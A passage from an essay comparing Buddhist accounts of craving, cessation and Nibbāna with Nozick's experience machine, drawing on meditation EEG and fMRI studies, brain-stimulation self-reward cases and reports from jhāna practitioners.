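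Two adjacent sayings in the *Itivuttaka* support different interpretations of Nibbāna. The saying about the unconditioned supports reading it as a reality, while the saying about the two kinds of Nibbāna supports reading it as extinction. A reader who prefers either interpretation still has to explain the other saying.

### How a stopped mind starts again

The monk's mind comes back after the cessation attainment, which raises a puzzle that death doesn't. In *On Being Mindless* (1986), the philosopher of religion Paul Griffiths takes the attainment to be a state without any mental events and asks what could cause the first mental event afterwards. This was a serious problem for Buddhist philosophers who thought each moment of mind arises from the moment just before it.

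Griffiths compares the solutions of several schools. Theravādins could appeal to the continuing life of the body, as Sāriputta does when he distinguishes vitality from feeling. The Vaibhāṣikas, an Indian school which held that past things still exist, said that the last moment of mind before the gap causes the first moment after it. Some of their critics suggested that the body carries "seeds" of the mind through the gap. The Yogācāra school proposed a "store consciousness" that continues beneath ordinary consciousness. If Yogācāra is right, the monk isn't completely mindless, and someone could ask Udāyin's question again about whatever remains.

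Griffiths also thinks the attainment of cessation fits badly with the rest of Buddhist practice. Insight meditation is supposed to teach people how things are, and nobody can learn while their mind has stopped. Sāriputta's discourse has this problem because he mentions cessation and seeing with wisdom together. If the monk perceives nothing during the attainment, he must see with wisdom before or after it.

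### Recordings of meditators

A few research groups have recorded meditators who say that their consciousness stops. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of event. A brief cessation is a gap of seconds or less that can happen unexpectedly during deep meditation. Meditators enter the cessation attainment deliberately and decide beforehand how long it will last, up to a traditional limit of seven days. They are supposed to need insight and mastery of all four absorptions and the four formless attainments to do this. *Some comments on Cessations of consciousness in meditation* objects that Laukkonen and colleagues confuse the absorptions described in the discourses with Buddhaghosa's, but calls this a minor flaw.

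Most of the published data concern brief cessations in one man. *Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation “cessation” experiences using EEG spectral analysis* (Chowdhury, van Lutterveld and colleagues, 2023) reports 29 recording sessions with the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, a co-author who had about 23,000 hours of practice. Ingram graded 69 cessations for quality, and the researchers analysed 37 of the best. His alpha waves, a brain rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second, weakened steadily in the 40 seconds or so before each cessation and were weakest immediately afterwards.

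The length of the gaps is partly guesswork. The researchers located each gap by an involuntary eye blink. In one session, Ingram had seven cessations and pressed a button after each, typically 3.6 seconds from the start of the blink.

Later papers reanalysed the same 37 events. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used alpha waves again and found that communication across the brain declined before a cessation and recovered after it. The most recent analysis, *Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events* (van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues, 2026), measured how strongly the brain's activity depends on its own recent past. On its scale, 0.5 means random noise, and values near 1 mean that the past has a long influence. The average rose sharply starting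 about 11 seconds before a cessation, dipped to 0.81 around the onset and jumped to 0.96 in the next two seconds. Anaesthesia also raises this measure, so it doesn't help Buddhists distinguish cessation from anaesthesia.

The three analyses all use one man's recordings, so they are not independent replications. Van Lutterveld and colleagues mention only one other study of brief cessations, which covered six events in two people. They also acknowledge that their comparison periods came from the same meditation sessions, that Ingram assigned the quality grades himself, and that researchers still debate whether cessation is related to ordinary mind blanking. Ingram chairs a charity that has funded the senior author's research programme and might benefit from the publicity.

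Data on longer cessations are even scarcer. Fundação Bial's *Voluntarily turning off consciousness* describes preliminary results in which alpha waves during extended cessation were less synchronized than during waking or a nap, similar to the pattern under ketamine or propofol. *Neural complexity and extended cessations* (Shinozuka and Sacchet, 2025) is a conference poster on magnetic and electrical recordings of the state.

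Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest report, in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*. They scanned three men, aged 32, 46 and 66, who said they could enter the state at will. Each man attempted it in three 15-minute sessions, after forming the intention to stay in it that long. He pressed a button as he began and again when he came out. For comparison, the men counted down from 10,000 in fives or silently recalled the past week.

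During cessation, activity at neighbouring points in parts of the visual cortex and brainstem was more synchronised than during the comparison tasks. It was less synchronised in regions that deal with memory, value and bodily feeling, including the insula, which helps to make bodily sensations feel pleasant or unpleasant. This is roughly what one would expect if feeling had stopped. But in the oldest man, who used a different method of entry, some of the differences outside the sensory areas went the other way. The scans also cannot show that experience had stopped, so the researchers had to rely on what the men said later. They admit that they need to compare cessation with deep absorption in the same people before they can firmly tell the two apart.

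Fifteen minutes is much closer to the classical attainment than three seconds, but still far from seven days. Kāmabhū says that a monk in the attainment has stopped breathing, whereas Yang and colleagues think the brainstem activity they observed helped keep basic functions such as breathing going. They do not claim that their participants reached what the texts describe.

The men reported that they typically felt a strong and lasting peace after cessation, and many described a deep joy. That may be a good reason to practise it. But this peace and joy are pleasant feelings, which the men could have only once they were conscious again. Udāyin was asking about the fifteen minutes of cessation that came before.

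## Buddhist and Western objections to the experience machine

Western philosophers who reject engineered bliss usually argue from a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and rarely cite craving. Nozick imagines a machine that can give a person any experience she wants. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay outside to help them.

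Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. First, we want to do things, such as write a novel, and sometimes we want the experience only because we want to do the thing. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither kind nor unkind, brave nor cowardly. Third, the machine confines its user to a world that people have made up, cut off from any deeper reality.

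*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974 and 1989) includes a later passage with an example that needs no machine. A man is proud of his art and never learns that the critics who praise it snicker behind his back, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would wish such a life on their child, however good it felt. Nozick concludes that we want a real connection with the world rather than a life of delusion. He adds that this connection is valuable whether or not we desire it.

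### How many people would refuse?

For decades, many philosophers treated people's refusal to enter the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. According to the argument set out in *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), most reasonable people, when told to ignore their duties to others, say they prefer reality to the machine, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* adds the step that reality matters to so many people because it really is valuable.

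Experiments by De Brigard (2010), Weijers (2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*), and Hindriks and Douven (2018) have challenged this argument. The figures in the table come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Researchers | What they asked people to consider | Share choosing reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weijers | Nozick's machine, as he described it in 1974 | 84% |
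| Hindriks and Douven | A shorter description of the machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill in place of the machine | 47% |
| Weijers | A machine for a stranger who has already spent half his life in one | 45% |
| De Brigard | Leaving a machine that the reader is already in | 13% |

De Brigard told students that their lives so far had been a simulation and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. He wrote three versions and gave each to 24 students. In one, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison. In another, the student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and the third didn't describe the life outside. The encyclopedia does not say which version its 13% figure comes from. If it comes from the prison version, it mainly reflects people's wish to avoid prison.

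De Brigard concludes that people are averse to leaving the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He still defends this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also mentions aversion to risk. Rowland objects that in the reversed cases, where people are already in the machine, the same bias favours staying in it.

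The stranger in Weijers's experiment was meant to solve this problem, since half of his life had been real and half had not. Of the students, 55% thought he should choose the machine. In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers had argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse. His own comparisons only partly support that explanation. Refusals were about 40 percentage points lower in the stranger's version than in Nozick's. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 of those points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and giving the stranger a half-simulated past for another 12. Even if choosing for someone else also weakens status quo bias, the 16 points from removing details have another cause, which is that many people had not accepted the story. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine rejected one of its stipulations,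 for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who takes the pill, unlike someone in the experience machine, still sees and deals with the real world, so the choice is between feeling wonderful and having feelings that suit the circumstances.

Other philosophers have tried to avoid status quo bias by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. When Rowland asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, over 90% picked the real one, but they could not answer that the lives were equally good. Choosing the real life also sacrifices no pleasure in this comparison, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case she is wrong.

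Together, the experiments make the original 84% poor evidence that contact with reality is valuable. But they don't show that people are indifferent to reality, since nearly half still chose it for the stranger. And if the value of reality doesn't depend on our desires, as Nozick says, no survey could refute it.

None of this should worry a Buddhist much, because the Buddha thought that craving distorts ordinary preferences. For the same reason, a Buddhist can't cite the 84% who refused the machine as support. Some of them may have refused out of attachment to their familiar lives, and would become just as attached to the machine after a few years inside it.

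### Is nibbāna a very long run on the machine?

In a footnote, Nozick says that some religious views promise eternal bliss or nirvana from contact with a transcendent reality, but have not sufficiently distinguished this from "merely a very long run on the experience machine".

The objection to the experience machine applies well to the Buddhist heavens, and the Buddha would have agreed with it. Baka, the god who thought his world was permanent, had been content for an immensely long time and was mistaken about his situation. The objection applies less well to nibbāna, because Sāriputta denies that the happiness of nibbāna is a feeling at all. The machine could give a man fifty years of seeming to be a serene monk, but that wouldn't guarantee that he had become an arahant, someone in whom craving can no longer arise. If he came out and begged to go back, his craving would show that he had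 never been one.

Nozick also imagines a transformation machine, which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. The end of craving is more like the result of that machine than like a long series of experiences. In a footnote, Nozick also complains that people who hope to merge with a higher reality do not make clear why this is desirable or where it leaves us. This complaint is harder to answer, and a Buddhist who says that no description applies to an arahant after death has much the same problem.

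### What makes a life go well for a Buddhist?

Nozick argues against any theory on which only experience matters to a person's well-being, and it isn't obvious that Buddhists reject such theories. *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics* (Harris 2014) compares the ancient Indian texts with three kinds of Western theory. Mental-state theories, including hedonism, count only how life feels from the inside. Desire theories say that well-being consists in getting what you want. Objective-list theories say that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for you whether you want them or not.

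Harris argues that Buddhist texts don't settle which theory of well-being is right, but would rule out most of what each theory normally counts as good. A Buddhist mental-state theory would count a mind free of craving and pain as good, but not most ordinary pleasures. A desire theory would have to exclude craving but could include other motives, since even the Buddha needed some motivation to go on his daily alms round, which he did without craving. It would count only the desires of someone who understood how unsatisfying most worldly aims are. An objective list would contain mainly the virtues that lead to liberation.

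Some scholars favour the objective list theory. Harris cites Damien Keown, who holds that nibbāna consists of virtuous states that are good in themselves, and Charles Goodman, who adds pleasurable states to the list. Goodman doesn't convince Harris, because the texts might value the virtues only as a means of ending suffering. Harris leaves the question open, since all three theories, in these narrower forms, recommend a life devoted to ending craving.

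The experience machine makes it harder to leave open whether wisdom is good in itself or only felt states matter. Suppose that, for the rest of his life, the machine gave a man exactly what an arahant feels. He would lack nothing if only felt states matter, but if wisdom is good in itself, he might lack something very important, because he could feel wise without understanding anything.

The latent tendencies make it awkward for a Buddhist to accept a strict mental-state theory, which holds that only experience matters. On this theory, a tendency to lust that never affects her consciousness can't be bad for her. If she thinks it is bad anyway, she has rejected the theory, even though everything she cares about is still in the mind.

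### What the machine could fix

Harris divides Buddhist complaints about pleasure into those that blame the world and those that blame the mind. In a second-century poem by Aśvaghoṣa, the future Buddha turns away from a roomful of courtesans because the world is impermanent. He says he would enjoy such things too if there were no old age, disease or death. In another story, Bhaddiya, a king who became a monk, keeps exclaiming "what bliss" as he meditates. As a king he had been terrified of losing his wealth despite all his guards, though Harris remarks that an army of invincible golems might have let him sleep soundly.

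A reliable experience machine would serve the same purpose as the golems. Simulated courtesans need never age, and nobody could steal a simulated palace. The user would still die, but until then the machine would resolve most of the complaints that blame the external world.

The experience machine doesn't resolve the complaints about the mind itself. Elsewhere in the poem, the Buddha says that pleasures no more satisfy a man full of desires than firewood satisfies a fire. Harris says that, by this logic, a roomful of women whose beauty never faded would be the worst possible torment for someone who still craved. He thinks such a person is subtly dissatisfied from moment to moment, even when he believes he is having a wonderful time.

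This objection faces a problem because Nozick's machine can supply any experience. The technicians can leave out any dissatisfaction the user would feel, and a hedonist will ask why dissatisfaction he doesn't feel counts as suffering.

A Buddhist can object to the experience machine by appealing to what the tradition calls conditioned suffering. On Harris's account, every experience of an unliberated person is unsatisfactory because it belongs to a system of craving and ignorance that keeps producing pain. He compares this to a relationship with an abusive partner, in which anxiety about when the violence will return spoils even the good weekends. Nozick's machine could leave out the anxiety, but in his original version the user comes out every two years with all her old cravings, so she still faces more pain. The objection is less persuasive if she never comes out and never suffers again,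 unless there is another life after this one.

### Where the objections meet and part

Nozick and the Buddhists agree that someone can feel wonderful and still be badly off because he is deluded. The artist with the treacherous friends is much like the blind man who was pleased with his oily rag. Both also ask whether a response suits its object. Nozick wants "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", and Harris explains craving as a demand for lasting satisfaction from things that can't last.

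But Nozick and the Buddhists have different delusions in mind. The artist is wrong about his critics, his wife and his children. If they all sincerely loved him and his work, Nozick would have no complaint left, but a Buddhist would still object that the man takes his fame and his family to be lasting and truly his own. The future Buddha left a life of real palaces and real musicians. Nozick could not have objected that this life was unreal, though he might also have found it shallow.

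In the reverse case, kidnappers put an arahant in the tank while he is asleep. He wakes up with many false beliefs about where he is and whom he is talking to. On Nozick's view he has lost something of great value, but on the Buddhist view he has lost nothing that matters to his liberation, because craving still doesn't arise in him. He may not care much that an apple in his hand is simulated. Harris says an arahant uses the word "apple" as a convenient label for passing sights and tastes, without believing in a lasting object behind them.

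The Buddhist and Western objections also differ on personal projects. Nozick objects that the machine's user never actually writes a novel, but a Buddhist monk has given up writing novels, along with a career and a family. Harris says that a Buddhist can regard even the enjoyment of poetry and the raising of children as "unfortunate snares". He concedes that long friendships and care for one's children are harder to criticize, because they resemble the love and compassion that Buddhists praise. But a Buddhist would value them for that resemblance, not as someone's chosen achievements.

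Buddhists have a better account than Nozick of what a man floating in the experience machine's tank is like. Nozick says there is no fact about this, but the man could keep his dispositions in the tank, just as a brave man is still brave when he is asleep. In Buddhist terms, keeping them would not be good for him, because they include the tendencies to lust, aversion and ignorance.

Neither side objects to every use of such a device. Nozick allows that a short stay on the machine might teach people something or change them in ways that help in their actual lives. Ānanda similarly advised that a monk can examine absorption and learn from it, as long as he doesn't mistake it for the end of the path.

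### The raised baseline and the craving remover

Nozick would have little to object to in the raised baseline. Someone who has had this treatment still does his own work, remains the same sort of person and knows his friends as they really are. The people who preferred Hindriks and Douven's pill to ordinary life were choosing something closer to this than to the tank. Nozick might worry about whether the person's feelings fit his circumstances, since we also want emotions other than happiness, and grief over a friend's death should perhaps be more than a brief dip in bliss. But that is an objection to how high the baseline is set, and a more modest treatment would meet it.

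A Buddhist would welcome the man's relief but say that the treatment had not addressed his real problem, which is that he still craves and still expects lasting satisfaction from things that will end. This objection does not depend on how good he feels, so a more modest setting would not answer it.

A Buddhist would judge the craving remover more favourably than a Western critic would, because the surgery ends the woman's craving. The Buddhist would still ask whether it had also removed her delusion.

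Nozick would treat the craving remover as a transformation machine. Some people would refuse to use such a machine because it seems like cheating, but he replies that the new level it brings them to is no less earned than what people get from their genes and early childhood. He objects to unlimited use, which would leave no obstacles to overcome. The craving remover works only once, so that objection does not apply to it.

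Nozick would mainly care about what the woman still wants to do. If she can be motivated without craving, as Harris says the Buddha was, she might go back to her novel the next morning and write it more calmly. If her ambition to write it was a form of craving, she might leave it unfinished and not mind. Nozick would then have reason to think she had lost something, even if she didn't miss it, but a Buddhist who shared the monks' view of worldly ambition would not.

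## Does intense pleasure increase craving? Evidence from brains and meditators

The Buddha said that people who indulge in sensual pleasure crave it more and more, just as the leper's sores get worse the more he burns them. If this is true of pleasure in general, someone with a pleasure implant should crave it more as she uses it. This prediction is part of the Buddhist case against engineered bliss. There is some evidence to test it, because researchers have put electrodes into the reward systems of rats and a few people, and have scanned meditators during absorption.

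### Rats with a lever

In Olds's early experiments, a rat stepped on a pedal about 25 times in its first hour even if the pedal did nothing, because the pedal was by the only opening in the box. After that, the rat nearly stopped pressing it. When the pedal delivered rewarding current, the rat pressed it at least 200 times an hour.

*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that in later experiments, rats ran uphill over hurdles or endured shocks from an electrified grid to reach the lever that delivered the current. With unlimited access, rats may press it for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. The article also repeats an unpublished story about macaques that refused to let go of the control until a mechanic on the air force base where they lived used an airplane's landing-gear motor to pull it away.

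Rats also choose the current over food and water. A rat that has just received some current works harder for more, which *Dopamine and Beyond* calls the priming effect. This is close to what the Buddha described, because getting the reward increases the drive to get it again.

But control over the stimulation may matter as much as the stimulation itself. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers stimulated the same pathway in rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilized within one to three weeks and then rose. These rats received the current whatever they did, so they never had to choose between it and food. The result therefore doesn't quite refute the old belief that the reward overrides the need to eat, though the researchers say it does. It is little evidence about the pleasure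 implant, which its owner controls with a switch, but it is mildly encouraging for the raised baseline, which has no switch.

### What patients felt and did

Unlike rats, people can report what the current feels like, but the few who have had such electrodes were seriously ill, and the most famous of them had no power to negotiate with his doctor.

A 24-year-old man known as B-19 had epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in several parts of his brain, including the septal area, deep in the frontal lobes. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, say that stimulating the septal area brought pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's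 counts of how often B-19 stimulated himself when given a push button. He pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour period, or about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested whenever Heath took it away. Popular accounts sometimes give other numbers. Gizmodo, for example, reports 850 presses in three hours.

B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and Heath used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. The researchers wanted the treatment to work, which could more easily have biased their reports of his pleasure than their reports of his protests.

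*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations and began to stimulate herself compulsively. She liked to keep the current at 75% of its maximum and add short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but never led to orgasm. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case description at length.

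At her worst she did this all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, carried on through episodes of racing heartbeat, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged others to limit her access, but she soon demanded the stimulator back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, and did almost nothing besides use the stimulator.

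She closely resembles the Buddha's leper, even in having a sore. She enjoyed the current and could see that it was harming her, but she couldn't stop using it.

The third patient did much better. He was a 33-year-old German with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and his electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells his case from a 2012 paper by Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins. Synofzik, a neurologist, tried several voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

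| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, at which he felt more or less normal. The next day he still felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and after a while the man stopped coming to his checkups.

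Perhaps a few minutes at 4 volts had made 3 volts less satisfying, which would be a small case of pleasure increasing craving. But he asked for only a little more, and he had found 5 volts too much. Many people would make the same request without feeling compelled to.

Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that doctors who stimulate the reward system will end up with patients "who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer, who treats depression by stimulating that system, replied that he had never seen even mild mania in his patients, and that too much current at worst made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. That doesn't quite answer her, since a person can crave more current without being manic. But Mayberg didn't offer a case, and the magazine then found one, Portenoy's, from 1986.

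Mayberg described a patient with a past alcohol problem who went home after her operation and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. Mayberg, who doesn't aim for euphoria, had to explain that this wouldn't happen. The patient craved a pleasure that the device had never given her, and a Buddhist would say that she already had the tendency to crave before the operation.

### Wanting without liking

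Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge thought so too. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he recalls that experiments on food reward in rats forced him and his colleagues to distinguish liking from wanting, which they had always treated as the same thing. Liking is the enjoyment of a reward, and wanting is the pull towards it. A cue such as the smell of a bakery can trigger wanting in someone who has just eaten.

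Rats and human babies lick their lips at sugar water and gape at anything bitter, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a taste without asking it. The forum post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* collects evidence that liking and wanting can come apart:

- Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food, but they don't show more signs of liking it when they get it.
- People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone else.
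- Drugs that block dopamine leave the pleasure of cocaine and amphetamine intact but reduce the desire for more.

Wanting also seems to depend on stronger brain systems than liking does. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson, who attribute wanting to "large and robust" brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to "smaller and fragile" ones that don't depend on it. According to *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, liking depends mainly on the brain's own opioids, which act at a few small "hotspots", including one in the nucleus accumbens.

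The two psychologists used this distinction to build a theory of addiction, which they reviewed three decades later in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). They propose that drugs make the dopamine system oversensitive for a long time in some vulnerable people, who then want the drug more and more without liking it more.

The Buddha would have recognized the pattern in Robinson and Berridge's vulnerable drug user, who has something like a latent tendency that each dose strengthens. But in their theory the drug increases wanting through its effect on the dopamine system, not through how good it feels. The same may be true of many "pleasure" electrodes, which would support Pearce's remark about "desire centers". Heath concluded from two earlier patients that people will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure (*Electrical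 Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*). *Physical Control of the Mind* describes 23 patients with schizophrenia whom septal stimulation made more alert but only sometimes euphoric.

B-19 and the man with the accumbens electrodes both described intense pleasure, and Portenoy's patient also found the current pleasurable, at least at first. But pleasure doesn't explain why she kept turning the dial through two years of anxiety.

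The electrode studies therefore support the Buddhist warning about craving better than they support the claim that pleasure causes it. If the brain produces liking and wanting separately, an engineer might be able to increase one without changing the other. The early texts also allow for pleasure without craving, since an arahant has pleasant feelings but craves nothing. But "wanting" in this sense is much narrower than *taṇhā*, so a device that did not affect the dopamine system might not be addictive and still leave its user afraid of dying.

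Opioid drugs are a discouraging precedent for such a device. They act on the chemical system most closely linked to liking, and people get badly addicted to them. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that their theory covers these drugs too, but acknowledge that other researchers disagree. If they are right, it may be hard to boost enjoyment with a drug without also increasing craving for it.

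### Absorption in the scanner

Absorption might bring great pleasure with little craving. Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, tested whether it involves the brain's reward system. They scanned a 53-year-old man with 17 years of training and about 6,000 hours of practice while he moved from the second absorption to the formless attainment of infinite space. They left out the first absorption because it made his head move too much.

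In these states, the signal averaged 0.88% above its resting level in the nucleus accumbens and 1.44% above it in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, where activity tracks how pleasant people say a taste, smell or piece of music is. The researchers checked whether he was rocking slightly or recalling happy scenes. Activity in the areas for movement, sight and hearing had dropped, which counts against both.

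The accumbens signal peaked in the second absorption, fell almost to its resting level in the third, and was below that level by the absorption of infinite space. This fits the traditional description rather well, in which rapture fades between the second absorption and the third. The orbitofrontal signal fits less well because it peaked in the fourth absorption, where feeling is supposed to be neutral. However, Hagerty and colleagues warn that a single distraction could have altered the reading for any one state.

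The man compared the second absorption to opening a birthday present and finding what he most wanted, yet his reward system was only moderately active. The researchers suggest that a modest reward signal feels enormous when the rest of the brain is quiet. If so, absorption, unlike drugs, produces bliss without driving the reward system harder.

The researchers also write that meditators report "negative tolerance", reaching the same state faster and with less effort over time, and that no one has reported withdrawal symptoms after stopping. They didn't test these reports. They think the low accumbens signal in the state of infinite space may be a sign of short-term tolerance after all, and they advise caution about any method of stimulating one's own reward system. One of the researchers, Leigh Brasington, teaches absorption meditation.

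The scan can't show whether the man was free of craving. As *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* explains, stimulating the accumbens in rodents can change either liking or wanting, depending on the exact spot, and an ordinary scanner can't distinguish spots so close together.

In 2024, Ganesan and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had used this kind of scan on absorption. Yang, Potash and colleagues reported a much larger study in a November 2025 preprint, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*. They scanned 20 meditators, who had practised for about 20,500 hours on average, in a 7-tesla machine as the meditators went through all four absorptions and all four formless attainments.

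The lower orbitofrontal reading during absorption in the new study need not contradict the old results, because the two teams measured different things. Hagerty's team measured how strong the signal was compared with rest. Yang's team measured how closely the signals at neighbouring points rose and fell together, as in the scans of extended cessation. It again used counting and memory tasks for comparison, because experienced meditators who are told to rest may start meditating. The second absorption could therefore strengthen the signal in a region while making neighbouring points less synchronised.

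Yang and colleagues also compared their brain maps with a large database of earlier studies. The maps for absorption resembled those for attention and were unlike those for fear, stress, loss and eating. The researchers conclude that absorption may counteract the brain patterns behind craving, and they suggest that magnetic stimulation or ultrasound might one day help patients reach it. But they did not measure craving. They gave the meditators a questionnaire about non-attachment, but they had no comparison group and no scores from before training, so they can't show that absorption made anyone less attached.

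### Why aren't meditators hooked?

The most direct evidence comes from people who can enter absorption and describe its effects on them. Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher, has called it far better than sex. According to Astral Codex Ten, he can reach it on demand, keeps up a normal job and social life, and often forgets that he can. He now rarely practises it, and told Asterisk magazine that it is like drinking when you are thirsty, because once you have had enough water you think about something else.

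The writer Sasha Chapin had a similar experience. Absorption was the core of his meditation for two months, and then he got bored. In *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*, he says he now goes back to it once or twice a month. He thinks drugs are more addictive partly because people can combine them with parties, friends and status, and can use them to numb other pain. Absorption takes too much concentration for that.

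Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas* includes other explanations. One reader proposed that absorption is like a slow-release drug because it takes so long to reach, but another replied that he can get there in a second. A third said that when he was learning, grasping at an approaching wave of pleasure pushed it away, so he had to learn to stop grasping before he could enter the first absorption.

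These reports fit Dhammadinnā's exception for the pleasure of the first absorption and give some support to Arbel's claim that people enter it by letting go. But they come from people who chose to write about their bliss. In the same discussion, 21 readers said they had experienced absorption and 7 doubted that the descriptions were true, but these counts don't show how often absorption causes problems. Stephen Zerfas, who wrote in to say that absorption isn't addictive, runs a company that teaches it on retreats.

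Another problem is that people who learn absorption may be unusually safe to begin with. Cammarata has had a high baseline mood since childhood and had therapy before he succeeded. Chapin says he could do it only after he stopped hating himself. The writer for Asterisk, who reached the first absorption in her first hour of practice on one of Zerfas's retreats, was already happy and had never felt drawn to phone notifications. None of them resembles a man in custody with suicidal depression or a woman in constant pain.

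Within two days, she found the first absorption cloying, and it began to come on when she didn't want it, leaving her grinning "like a fool". She felt trapped because she had to pass through it to reach the calmer states. By the next day it had mellowed and she enjoyed it again. Her reaction was nearly the opposite of craving, though she had still lost control over a pleasure.

Access to absorption doesn't reliably weaken other desires either. Cammarata says he is less interested in casual sex than he was, but Chapin's desire for pleasure didn't change. Astral Codex Ten points out that a number of famous meditation teachers have had sex scandals, including one who taught courses on absorption. A man who gets bored of bliss after two months and looks for something more interesting isn't free from craving, because he still wants something, as King Koravya did.

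Compulsion seems to depend less on how intense a pleasure is than on how a person gets it. Portenoy's patient could turn a dial whenever she felt bad, which took no skill or peace of mind. The meditators had to calm down and stop grasping first, so absorption was hardest to reach when they might have used it as an escape.

The absorption inducer would remove that safeguard. Its wearer could press the button in the middle of a quarrel, however badly she wanted the bliss. If absorption itself loosens craving, as Arbel thinks, she may come out of it less inclined to press the button again. If the years of learning to reach absorption are what loosen craving, she would get the monk's pleasure without that benefit, and could trigger it at will, like the patient with the dial. We can't tell from Cammarata's and Chapin's reports which would happen, because both men had to learn to reach absorption.

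## Is suffering in the feeling or in the reaction to it?

Doctors gave Portenoy's patient her electrode to relieve chronic pain, and she ended up using it all day for pleasure. The Buddha describes this move from pain to pleasure in his discourse on the two darts, often called the two arrows. In the same discourse, he claims that part of what makes pain bad can stop while the pain continues. If he is right, someone who wants less suffering has an alternative to engineered bliss.

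### The second dart is also a feeling

In *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36*, the Buddha explains that an ordinary person in pain grieves, weeps and beats his breast, and so "feels two feelings", one bodily and one mental. He is like a man struck by one dart and then immediately by another. A trained disciple feels only the first. The old commentary adds that the second dart lands an inch or two from the first wound and hurts more.

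In the discourse, the second dart is a feeling, like the first. People often sum the discourse up by saying that pain is inevitable but suffering is optional, as if only pain were a feeling and suffering were a reaction to it. The commentaries, which Bodhi summarizes in a note, classify the second dart as displeasure, meaning painful mental feeling. Arahants and non-returners no longer feel displeasure, but everyone with a body, even a Buddha, feels bodily pain.

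Suppose a pianist burns her hand on a pan. The burn hurts. Then she remembers Friday's concert, is furious with herself for not using a cloth, and can't stand that her hand is still throbbing. These reactions hurt too. A hedonist can accept this much of the discourse, because he already wants people to have fewer bad feelings, and the Buddha has pointed out a source of them that burn cream doesn't treat.

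### Pleasure as an escape from pain

The ordinary person in the discourse resents his pain and turns to sensual pleasure, the only escape he knows. For example, a man with a bad back might drink whisky every evening because it helps, and never find out whether he could have the backache without resenting it.

The translators differ over what the whisky does to him. In Bodhi's version, a tendency to lust "lies behind" his delight in pleasure, so he must have had it already. In Nyanaponika's, the tendency "comes to underlie" his mind as he enjoys himself, which suggests that the whisky helps to create it. Nyanaponika's version makes the pleasure implant look more dangerous, because its owner would strengthen her tendency to lust every time she used it to get rid of a headache.

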